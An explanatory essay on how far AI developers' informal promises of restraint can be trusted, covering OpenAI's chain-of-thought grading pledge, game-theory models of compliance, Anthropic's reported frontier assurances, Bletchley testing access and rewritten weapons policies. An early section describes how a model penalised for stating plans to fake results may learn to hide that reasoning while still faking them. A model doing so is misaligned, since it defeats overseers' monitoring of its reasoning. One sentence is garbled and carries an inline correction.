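# Can AI developers' informal promises not to do something be relied on?

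## What it takes for a promise not to do something to hold

AI companies have often said that they would not do certain things, such as push the state of the art forward, build weapons, release a model before outsiders had tested it, or train past certain limits. Most of these statements are informal commitments, meaning stated intentions that no contract, law or treaty makes binding. Some appear in published policies. Others were posted on social media or made in private, and outsiders know of the private ones only second-hand. Governments, competitors and employees still plan around these commitments, especially when they come from frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models.

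One such promise comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and concerns how it trains its models. It takes two technical terms to follow.

The first is chain of thought, the running text a model writes as it works on a hard problem. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can get only so far in a single step of computation, so it writes an intermediate result on a kind of scratchpad, reads it back in and continues from there. People or other AI systems can read this text for signs of a plan to cheat.

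The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored higher. The grader is often another language model reading a transcript. If the grader marks a model down for writing that it could fake a result, the model may learn to stop writing this but still fake the result.

OpenAI says it guards against this. In a May 2026 announcement, reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, it wrote, "We avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL," where "misaligned" means aimed at something the developer did not intend. OpenAI also disclosed in the announcement that some graders had accidentally scored chains of thought, and that this had affected models already released.

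### Five questions to ask of a promise

Five questions bring out what a promise like this is worth.

1. Who promised whom? OpenAI addressed the public at large. No particular party holds the promise, so nobody has standing to demand an account or to release the company from it.

2. In what words? "Avoid" is weaker than "never", and the sentence describes a present practice without undertaking to continue it. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the commitments of AI companies, urges them to keep explanations of their plans distinct from binding commitments. OpenAI's sentence could pass for either.

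3. Which activity? Penalising misaligned reasoning is a narrower act than letting a grader see the reasoning at all. In September 2026 OpenAI put forward the broader rule, that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The broader rule is also the easier one to check. An inspector only has to look at what text went into the grader, whereas for the narrow rule the inspector has to work out what the grader's scores responded to.

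4. Who could see a breach? At first, only OpenAI. The company built a system that detects this kind of grading automatically and ran it over past training runs, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts. Redwood, an AI safety research group, read a draft of OpenAI's analysis, and OpenAI added answers to its most important questions. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis, but also wrote that it would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

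5. What would follow? OpenAI attached no consequence to the statement. It repaired the faulty training set-up and published its findings, and both steps were its own choice. The same gap runs through much weightier documents. Six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 that has no enforcement mechanism, no deadlines and no consequences for noncompliance, as the commentary in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out.

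Better drafting can improve the answers to the second and third questions, and to some extent the fifth. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky described "if-then commitments", under which a developer delays a model that has capability X until safeguards Y are in place. His example is a model that can talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

Turning that phrase into a test takes a lot of work. The ideal experiment would give amateurs the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group, but nobody could responsibly run it. Developers therefore use substitutes, from laboratory exercises with harmless stand-ins to written questions about biology. Because these are easier than the real task, he suggests acting when a model nears the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. If a promise is drafted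 this way, somebody can test whether its trigger has been met and check whether the developer responded as promised, though the promise still depends on who runs the test.

### Why restraint is harder to show than action

A developer that promises to publish a safety policy can keep the promise by publishing one, and anyone can check by reading it. A promise not to do something covers every training run, every team and every day for as long as it lasts, and keeping it produces no document or event that proves it was kept. A single breach is enough to show that the promise was broken, but even many checks that find no breach can't rule out one somewhere else.

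In the OpenAI case, the misconfigured grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, according to a figure Redwood Research cites. An inspector who drew 100 of those attempts at random would have had about a 22% chance (0.985 to the power of 100) of finding none that the misconfigured grader had scored. OpenAI found the problem because it could search its own records systematically.

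OpenAI also had not known that it was doing what it said it avoided. Anthropic, a rival developer, made a similar mistake in its own training. So even an honest developer's assurance that it has refrained can be no more reliable than its knowledge of its own operations. Verification, meaning gathering evidence that the developer does not control, has to deal with both dishonesty and ignorance, and the available methods differ considerably in how well they do this.

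### Breach, reinterpretation and revision

A promise can fail in three ways, which critics often conflate. The developer can breach it by doing what it promised not to do, reinterpret it so that it doesn't cover the act, or revise it.

OpenAI's practice on grading could have gone any of these ways. If a grader had lowered a model's score for misaligned reasoning, that would have been a breach, even if accidental. OpenAI called the episode accidental grading, though it could have argued that a grader that saw the reasoning but scored no differently had not "penalized" anything, and so had not broken the promise. That would have been a reinterpretation, and not an absurd one given the wording. Revision is also possible, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the September 2026 document behind the broader rule, presents its contents as "initial guidelines" that the company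 expects to evolve.

Distinguishing between breach, reinterpretation and revision matters because each requires different evidence. An outsider needs facts from inside the company to establish a breach. A reinterpretation may happen entirely in the open, with all the facts agreed, and the dispute is then about the original words and what the listener could reasonably take them to mean. To establish a revision, an outsider needs the old text, the new text and the dates, especially to see whether the change came before or after the act that the old text ruled out.

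A developer can revise a promise in good faith. It may learn that a rule was pointless or even harmful, and the field changes quickly enough for that to happen often. But others can't plan much around a promise that the developer can rewrite as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### What the words themselves add

Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) studies messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. It offers two tests for whether to believe a promise or other statement about what the speaker will do. The statement is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If you want to eat with a friend, telling them which restaurant you are going to passes both tests, because a lie would leave you eating alone.

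A promise of restraint between rivals is much less likely to hold. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, using a joint project in which each of two partners chooses high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack; if only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. A promise to work hard fails both tests, because the speaker does better by slacking whatever the partner does, and wants the partner to work hard whether or not the speaker does. A developer making a one-time decision about whether to hold back is in much the same position if it prefers everyone holding back to no one holding back but would gain most by going ahead alone.

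Repeated interaction can make a promise of restraint self-committing, but not self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin imagine two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut output and that both return to ordinary competition if either cheats. If the firms care enough about later periods, the offer is self-committing. It is still not self-signaling, because the proposer profits from its rival's cut for at least one period even if it never intended to cut its own output. Farrell and Rabin do not conclude that such talk has no effect, and they note that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices. This suggests that an AI developer's promise of restraint can help rivals settle on restraint, but is poor evidence that the developer is practising it.

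### When keeping the promise pays

A small model from the economics of repeated games shows how reliably violations must be detected for a promise to hold. In a repeated game, the parties face the same choice again and again and can reward or punish each other for past actions. Suppose several developers have promised not to do something, and one considers breaking the promise once.

- G is the one-time gain from the breach.
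- p is the chance that others detect it.
- L is the penalty on detection, such as fines, lost customers or departing staff.
- R is what everyone's continued restraint is worth to this developer in each period, compared with a collapse in which everyone does as they please.
- d, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer puts on the next period relative to the present one.

The breach brings in G whether or not anyone notices. If nobody does, the future looks as it did before. If somebody does, the developer pays L and the others drop their restraint from the next period on. That costs R in every later period, and since each period counts for d times the one before it, the whole loss comes to dR + d²R + d³R + …, which sums to dR/(1−d). The expected cost of the breach is p times the penalty and this loss together. Keeping the promise therefore pays if

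G ≤ p(L + dR/(1−d)).

If a single breach is not in the developer's interest under this condition, neither is a series of them, because the developer faces the same choice again after each undetected breach.

With the illustrative values G = 20, L = 10, R = 5 and d = 0.9, the lost future restraint is worth 0.9 × 5 / 0.1 = 45. Adding the penalty of 10 brings the total loss from a detected breach to 55, so the promise holds if p is at least 20/55, or about 0.36. Most of the deterrence comes from the lost future restraint, as the penalty alone would not deter a breach that gains 20, even if detection were certain.

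Now suppose that the wording is vague, and that only half of the acts others detect are recognised as breaches, because in the other half the developer argues successfully that the promise didn't cover what it did. The chance of consequences is then p/2, so the required p doubles to about 0.73. If fewer than about 36% of detected acts counted as breaches, even perfect surveillance would not be enough. Clear wording and good monitoring are therefore partial substitutes, and clear wording usually costs much less.

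A promise leaves less room for argument when it sets its limit with a number instead of an adjective. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed numerical limits that developers would commit not to cross.

The next table keeps the same G, L and R and varies only the weight on the future. "Unattainable" means the required chance of detection would exceed 1.

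| Weight on the next period (d) | Detection needed with clear wording | Detection needed if half of detected acts count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | unattainable |
| 0.6 | unattainable | unattainable |

The numbers are invented, but the terms combine in a similar way beyond this model. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents a theorem that covers any equilibrium of any repeated game. The gain from cheating cannot exceed the square root of the product of three quantities: a patience term, d/(1−d); the detectability of the cheating, meaning how far it shifts the odds of what others observe; and the variance of payoffs, which reflects how much rewards and punishments can move. Because the terms multiply, no amount of patience or punishment can deter an act that leaves no observable trace.

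The model also covers a developer that openly withdraws its promise before acting. Others are certain to notice, so p is 1, but the developer may avoid L because it has not broken a promise. In that case it compares G only with the loss of others' restraint. With d = 0.9, G is 20 and that loss is 45, so the developer keeps its promise. With d = 0.7, the loss falls to about 12, so it withdraws the promise.

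### What the model leaves out

In the model, nobody ever accuses an innocent party. Real evidence is noisy, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, works out how much noise reduces the gains from cooperation. Two partners each earn 2 per period if both work and nothing if both shirk, and a lone shirker earns 3 while the other loses 1. Neither sees what the other does, but both see the same signal, good or bad, which is more often good when both work. If they cooperate until the first bad signal and never again, cooperation is certain to end eventually, even if nobody cheats.

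Forgiving some bad signals helps, up to a point. If the chance of a good signal is a when both partners work and b when one of them shirks, the most each can earn this way is 2 − (1−a)/(a−b), provided the two always act alike. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, that is 1.75. With b = 0.8, which makes cheating hard to detect, it falls to 1. Once the partners are patient enough to cooperate at all, more patience does not raise this maximum.

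Much of this loss arises because a bad signal does not show who cheated, so the only punishment hurts both. If each partner produces a separate signal, the one with the bad signal can compensate the other without reducing their combined payoff, and both earn the full 2 on average. Fudenberg, Maskin and Levine (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved more generally that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation if, roughly, one player's cheating never looks the same in the public evidence as another's. So for AI developers, evidence that some company has trained past a shared limit is far less useful than evidence of which company did.

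Promises are harder to sustain when each party sees only its own private signal of what the other did. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) gives the example of secret price-cutting, and developers who watch each other through rumours and staff gossip are in a similar position. In a simple two-period case in Wolitzky's lecture, the errors in the parties' signals are unrelated and each party expects the other to comply, so a party that sees a bad signal attributes it to noise and doesn't respond. But a rival who knows that bad signals go unpunished has no reason to comply, so restraint fails from the start. One of the solutions economists have studied is to let the parties announce publicly what they saw.

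The model also leaves out people who keep a promise because they made it. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less than game theory predicts, and that in experiments with moderate stakes, many cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect the other side to. Staff who would find a breach repugnant impose a cost on the company even if no outsider finds out, so this cost does not depend on p. If it were 10 in the example above, the required p would fall from 0.36 to 0.18. Such staff may also speak up, which raises p. It is unclear how far this carries over from laboratory games to companies with billions at stake, and a company can replace its staff.

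Finally, a race lowers d, and this seems to me-free arithmetic the most damaging omission.

[Correction: the garbled sentence just above should read: "Finally, a race lowers d, and for AI this may be the most damaging omission."]

With the other numbers unchanged, the promise fails once d drops below two thirds, even if detection is certain. A developer that expects the next year or two to settle who wins has little reason to value restraint after that, and it probably also gains more from a breach. In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers said that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

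R can also be zero. If rivals never held back, a developer loses none of their restraint by breaking its promise, and in the example the penalty of 10 is set against a gain of 20. For such cases, AI Lab Watch recommends a conditional promise, in which a developer commits to a burdensome measure if it is assured that all other frontier developers will take it too, and explains what would count as assurance. This protects the developer from holding back alone, but the promise does not bind until somebody can produce credible evidence about every rival.

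## Promises whose text was never published: Anthropic and the frontier, Britain and pre-release testing

Outsiders can read OpenAI's promise about grading and argue about what its words cover, but two other well-known promises have no published text. Anthropic reportedly assured investors and others in private that it would not push forward the frontier, meaning the capability of the best existing models. In November 2023, the British government announced that AI companies had agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. Critics accuse companies of breaking both promises, while defenders reply that the companies may never have made them.

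### What people say Anthropic told them

The most quoted account comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave him the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." The public accounts do not date their conversation. A forum member who saw Moskovitz's own comment reports that it has since disappeared, so only other people's quotations of it remain.

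The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave a fuller account in March 2024, when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models, in a comment on *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* (2024), a thread on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. Gwern had talked with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He came away thinking that Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give outsiders access only to second-best models until somebody else released something stronger, and then catch up. Gwern wrote this about seventeen months after the conversation. Moskovitz's account was already public by then, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

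Other reports are second-hand. In the comments on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), a forum member recalled an Anthropic employee saying, roughly, that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack to keep its research relevant, but not at the actual front. Critics have since said that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the crypto exchange FTX, which had also invested in Anthropic, shared Moskovitz's impression.

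Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in the Claude 3 thread that before he joined, he never had the impression that Anthropic wouldn't advance the state of the art. He understood the strategy was to think carefully about when to release models, and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. He was denying a broader promise than the one Moskovitz and Gwern describe, which concerned only releases. In a later thread, *Anthropic AI made the right call* (2024), he said that what staff told people about releases had been general thoughts about strategy, never commitments. He had talked regularly with senior staff before joining and recalled hearing of such a promise only once, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider.

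Investors may have heard something different. A leaked pitch deck, which a critic quoted in the Claude 3 thread, predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up." The critic took this as a plan to race. Gwern saw no contradiction, arguing that a company can be far ahead without releasing its best model, and that new competitors would stay away if they knew Anthropic could answer any challenge by cutting prices or releasing the model it had held back. Still, it is hard to believe that investors asked for billions would have been content with a promise never to sell a better product than the main rival.

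### What Anthropic put in writing

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) comes closest to a public version of the promise. The company wrote that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It was now beginning to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had become smaller. One reader in the 2023 thread pointed out that "smaller" seems to mean Claude was still somewhat ahead.

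In the same essay, Anthropic argued that some safety research is only possible on frontier models, and that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act. Anthropic was describing its practice and the reasons for it, not promising to stay behind anyone.

Amodei's interviews are ambiguous in the same way. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration around ChatGPT, but that once it happened, the company did a lot "to stay on the frontier." On the Future of Life Institute's podcast he said that developers shouldn't be racing ahead, and that safety work needed models "reasonably close to state of the art." Listeners could take both remarks as confirmation whether they already believed that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the leaders or that it would keep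 up with them.

Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold back Claude is better evidence of what the company intended at the time, because it was costly. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) describes a start-up of about 50 people whose chief executive knew that releasing Claude could bring fame and fortune, but worried about the consequences. In February 2026, Amodei called the choice "very commercially expensive" and said he had wanted to avoid setting off an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). The decision does not by itself show that Anthropic promised to hold back later models.

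In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied further scaling to safety measures and included a pledge to pause. Some readers thought it clearly stated that Anthropic would advance the frontier as long as it could do so safely. A critic in the Claude 3 thread had read it as a set of rules for scaling "at or behind the frontier," since Anthropic hadn't announced any change of position. Under the policy, Anthropic also assesses a model's danger without regard to what other companies have released, to avoid a "race to the bottom," so a rival's release of a dangerous model doesn't justify a similar release by Anthropic. Under the rule Gwern remembers, however, a rival's release is what makes Anthropic's acceptable. Anthropic could follow both rules, but someone who knew only the written one would not guess the other.

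Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 and described the largest model, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence." In a footnote, it conceded that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The LessWrong post compiled the published scores, and this version of GPT-4 was ahead of Opus on every benchmark with results for both. The most likely exception was a test of graduate-level science questions, which nobody had yet run on the newer GPT-4. Another user tested both companies' models on 267 word puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. One person who had argued that Opus did not substantially advance the frontier used it for a day and decided that it did advance it a little, especially in coding.

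Anthropic's own answer was less hesitant, according to a forum member in the comments on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The commenter reports asking the company whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic reportedly said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at its release. If the report is accurate, it settles what Anthropic's policy was in 2024, but not what Amodei told people in 2022.

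### Three promises that sound alike

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several promises as one.

A promise that Anthropic "will not advance capabilities" would cover training as well as release. According to Perrigo, the first Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before, so training it may already have broken such a promise. By Gwern's account, the promise could not have covered training, because the plan he describes involved building models at or beyond the frontier.

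Gwern describes a promise that Anthropic "will not release first." Under that promise, Anthropic could train any model but would keep it from customers until a rival had one as good on the market. Moskovitz's version is looser because it includes the word "meaningfully," which allows small improvements on what rivals sell.

A promise that Anthropic "will try not to accelerate a race" states a goal without specifying any act, so it is very hard to say which releases it forbids. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, is quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* as saying, in roughly the same terms, that the company wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)." A launch that merely matches the competition can speed up a race, and TIME called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, Anthropic's latest "broadside" in its race with OpenAI. Even an unreleased model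 can do so. One forum member thought there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

| Model | "Will not advance capabilities" | "Will not release first" | "Will try not to accelerate a race" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, in training (2022) | Forbids, if it surpassed all other models | Allows | Probably allows |
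| First Claude, public release (2023) | Forbids, if it was still ahead | Forbids, if it was still ahead | Depends on the expected effect on rivals |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | Forbids, on Anthropic's own assessment | Forbids, unless only "meaningful" advances count | Depends on the expected effect on rivals |
| New Claude generation (May 2025) | Forbids, if its reported lead was real | Forbids, if its reported lead was real | Depends on the expected effect on rivals |
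| Mythos, for selected partners (April 2026) | Forbids, at least for its hacking skills | Depends on whether partner access is a release | Depends on the expected effect on rivals |

The later rows are harder to defend under the stricter readings. Goldman and Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet*, credited the May 2025 models with an edge over OpenAI and Google. Mythos was the first model to complete a long simulated network attack that British government testers use. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not put Mythos on general sale, but gave more than 40 technology companies early access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Someone who thinks only a public launch accelerates a race could call this restraint, but Gwern recalled a limit on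 access, and giving partners access would exceed it.

### The charge and the defence

Critics say that Anthropic knew many people believed it wasn't racing, and that it benefited from this belief. Engineers who worry about AI would rather work for such a company, and some people supported Anthropic for the same reason. If the company changed its mind after ChatGPT, as one commenter in the Claude 3 thread supposed, it should have told the people who had relied on the old plan. A critic in *Anthropic AI made the right call* added that the benchmark scores hardly matter, because once a company publicly boasts of breaking a promise, people have to hold it to the promise then or give up on enforcing it. The same critic reported that several employees no longer considered themselves bound, which would imply that a commitment had existed. But a point-by-point statement of the charge in the same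 thread concedes that nobody has quotes from the senior staff who supposedly gave private assurances.

Hubinger's explanation is "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone." Several things support it. If the company had had such a policy, he would probably have heard of it from the senior staff he talked to. Amodei's public remarks were about staying on or close to the frontier, and listeners could easily have mistaken a description of current strategy for a promise. Such a promise would also have been extraordinary. One commenter thought that almost no commercial organisation of more than three or four people could keep it, and that anyone who believed in it should ask what else they believed because they wanted it to be true. Another replied that it had seemed more plausible before ChatGPT, when there was far less money to be made. And if the promise contained the word "meaningfully,"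 Claude 3 may not have broken it, since it was at best a modest improvement on a model OpenAI had first released a year earlier.

I.e. the defence has two parts, that no promise existed and that Claude 3 would have complied with it anyway.

 The argument about compliance gets weaker with each later release in the table, while the argument about existence does not.

Hubinger's explanation also covers only the period when Anthropic didn't know what people believed. From March 2024 its employees were debating the matter in public, and in June the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* still complained that the company had not clarified its commitments. Anthropic would have needed only one sentence to follow AI Lab Watch's advice to keep plans separate from binding commitments.

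If there was a promise, it was made to particular people, unlike OpenAI's. Moskovitz could demand an explanation or release Amodei from his word, and outsiders can do neither. The wording survives only in paraphrase, and accounts differ on whether it covered training or release. Launches are public, so a release would be easy to see, but people would still disagree about whether it broke the promise. In the earlier worked example, a promise fails even under perfect surveillance if fewer than about 36% of detected acts count as breaches, and the word "meaningfully" could easily push the share below that. The clearest consequence on record is that Gwern, who according to another commenter sometimes shared ideas with Anthropic, said he would probably stop for a while.

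The record shows that two people left conversations with Amodei believing Anthropic had a policy of restraint on releases, and that Anthropic did hold back a model in 2022. We can't tell from it what Amodei said, whether he meant it as a commitment, or when his intentions changed. Anthropic may have broken a commitment or revised it without announcing the change, or the two people may have misunderstood him.

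### What Britain announced at Bletchley

The second case involves governments, and at least one side announced the agreement publicly. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies. The AI Safety Newsletter quotes him as saying they would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released." According to the government's more cautious press release, both sides had "recognised" their crucial role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment, and would collaborate on tests for harmful capabilities.

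These words leave open which models the companies would hand over, how long before release, and whether they would wait for the results. British officials still treated the matter as agreed. In February 2024 Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's new AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), wrote that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released," according to China Daily. People close to the companies had told the Financial Times that the companies had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of the institute's tests, and that they wanted the institute to work faster. That spring, UK AISI referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley" and said it had tested one frontier model before deployment.

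In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to models before release. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving access, and OpenAI and Meta had not given it for models they were about to launch. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement," and that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies having to go through separate procedures in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. A forum member later claimed to have heard privately, from people at the institute and at one of the companies, that Politico's report was very wrong and that DeepMind wasn't the only company to give access, but nobody has backed this up in public.

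### Was there a handshake?

The Center for AI Safety first wrote in its AI Safety Newsletter that leading companies had committed to sharing their models with the British institute before deployment. After readers asked where this commitment could be found, the Center changed the newsletter's opening to the much less specific claim that Sunak had announced a commitment to work together on testing.

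Its author still thought a handshake agreement was likely. Sunak had named companies and publicly announced an agreement, and it would be strange if they had not agreed to anything. When journalists later asked the companies why they had not given access, they talked about practical difficulties and other governments, and did not deny promising it. On this view, the companies violated the spirit of an understanding but not a specific written commitment.

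The sceptics' case is about equally good. Sunak had a strong incentive to claim more success than he had achieved. The published summit material that one sceptic found did not seem to include any promise by the companies to submit future models to the institute. The companies may have stayed silent because a company negotiating with a government gains little by contradicting its prime minister in the press. Clark's answer is consistent with either account, since he could have been explaining why Anthropic had not yet kept a promise or why it had been careful not to make one.

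It is unclear who promised whom, because Sunak spoke of "governments" in the plural. A company that gives its model to American testers can say that it is working with a government on testing before release. Hogarth's wording allows the same reply, even though he clearly had his own institute in mind. There is no text from the companies. The promised activity is also vague, because testers can be given different levels of access. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, DeepMind let some outside testers turn safety filters down or off. A tester who can't do this learns much less about what a model can do.

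A breach is easier to establish here than in Anthropic's case, since the institute knows which models it received and when. But the institute depends on the companies' goodwill to get the next model, so it has a reason to keep quiet about breaches. The public mostly learns of them from journalists, and the only penalty is embarrassment. The record therefore supports the claim that Britain announced an understanding and that several companies did not act on it as British officials had expected. It remains unknown whether any company had agreed to more than general cooperation.

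### Testing access since then

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the American institute that provide for access to new models before and after release, as Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reports. A written agreement at least settles whether the companies agreed to anything, but it guarantees little more if its wording is loose. For example, companies promised the White House in July 2023 to reward outsiders who report flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) describes reward programmes that exclude many flaws in the models themselves and still arguably comply.

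DeepMind, the one company Politico had credited with giving access, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first sharing it with the British institute. TIME confirmed this in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). A spokesperson said the company had shared the model with the institute, but did not claim it had done so before release. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as concentrating by then on closer relationships with testing bodies.

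Those relationships led to actual tests in 2026. In April the British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, published an evaluation of a preview of Mythos, which completed a 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. In September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release. But Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before launching that model for selected partners on 1 September, according to a Financial Times report that TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* (2026) relays but did not verify. Comparable American organisations did get access. The Financial Times called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, which is hard to reconcile with what TIME had confirmed about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

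Anthropic has not explained the decision. British officials reportedly fear that American developers are following a more protectionist US government, which temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June. US officials' own access has meanwhile widened since May, when Microsoft, Alphabet and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give them early access to new models (Olson, 2026, *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*). Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" because he considers the British institute more capable than its American counterpart.

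The British government did not accuse Anthropic of breaking the Bletchley agreement. A spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Anthropic broke the agreement with Mythos 5.1 if each company had agreed to let the British institute test its models, but not if companies had agreed to work with governments on testing, because American access was enough to satisfy that.

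## Published pledges that companies later rewrote: weapons and pauses

Nobody wrote down Anthropic's early assurances about the frontier in public, so outsiders can't compare them with the company's later conduct. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also published promises of restraint on their own websites, and each company later removed or rewrote its promise. Anyone can compare the old wording of these promises with the new, but people still disagree about what the old wording ruled out and whether the company was free to change it.

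### Google and the "principal purpose" of a weapon

In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles for the company's AI work, which he called "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions. Days earlier Google had confirmed that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, according to the Associated Press' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy, including "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury.

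Google's pledge on weapons can be read two ways. If "principal purpose" qualifies only the other technologies, Google ruled out all weapons. If it also qualifies weapons, Google ruled out only those meant mainly to injure people, and might still allow a system for jamming radar or shooting down missiles. Fortune (2018) read it the second way and complained that nobody could tell which weapons were meant. Google also wrote in the same post that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons." This statement is broader, but it describes what the company was doing at the time.

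"Directly facilitate" is just as hard to apply. Whether software that finds vehicles and people in drone footage directly facilitates injury depends on what the military does with the results, which the developer may never learn. Google gave up that contract, but it isn't obvious that the wording would have required it to.

The pledge clearly left other contracts open. Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. On a natural reading, the pledge also allowed general services such as data storage or translation, since injury isn't their principal purpose, even though an army can use them to plan an attack. Google promised to consider how easily a technology could be adapted to a harmful use, and whether it was selling a general tool or a custom one, but promising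 to consider these factors didn't rule out any particular contract.

Google removed the list in February 2025. It added a note dated 4 February to the top of the 2018 post, which alerts readers to "updates" and links to the current principles but doesn't say that the weapons pledge is gone.

A breach would have been hard to prove before then. An outsider would have needed to see a contract and know how the customer used the product, and Google could still have argued about which purpose was the principal one. The clearest sign of harm to Google comes from inside the company. Outside experts who graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted complaints of retaliation and "employee dissent over military contracts" at Google DeepMind, though they did not tie the dissent to the 2025 change in particular.

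### OpenAI and "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then deleted "military and warfare" and told users not to harm themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example.

OpenAI did not announce the deletion. It wrote in its changelog that it had updated the page "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. Palazzolo writes in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change went mostly unnoticed until the following Friday, when The Intercept published *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

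The experts The Intercept consulted saw the new policy as a retreat. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had flagged the risks of military use in a paper with OpenAI researchers, said the policy put legality ahead of safety, and pointed out that developing weapons and waging war are often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought a ban on "weapons" alone could leave OpenAI free to support the rest of a military operation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, but declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

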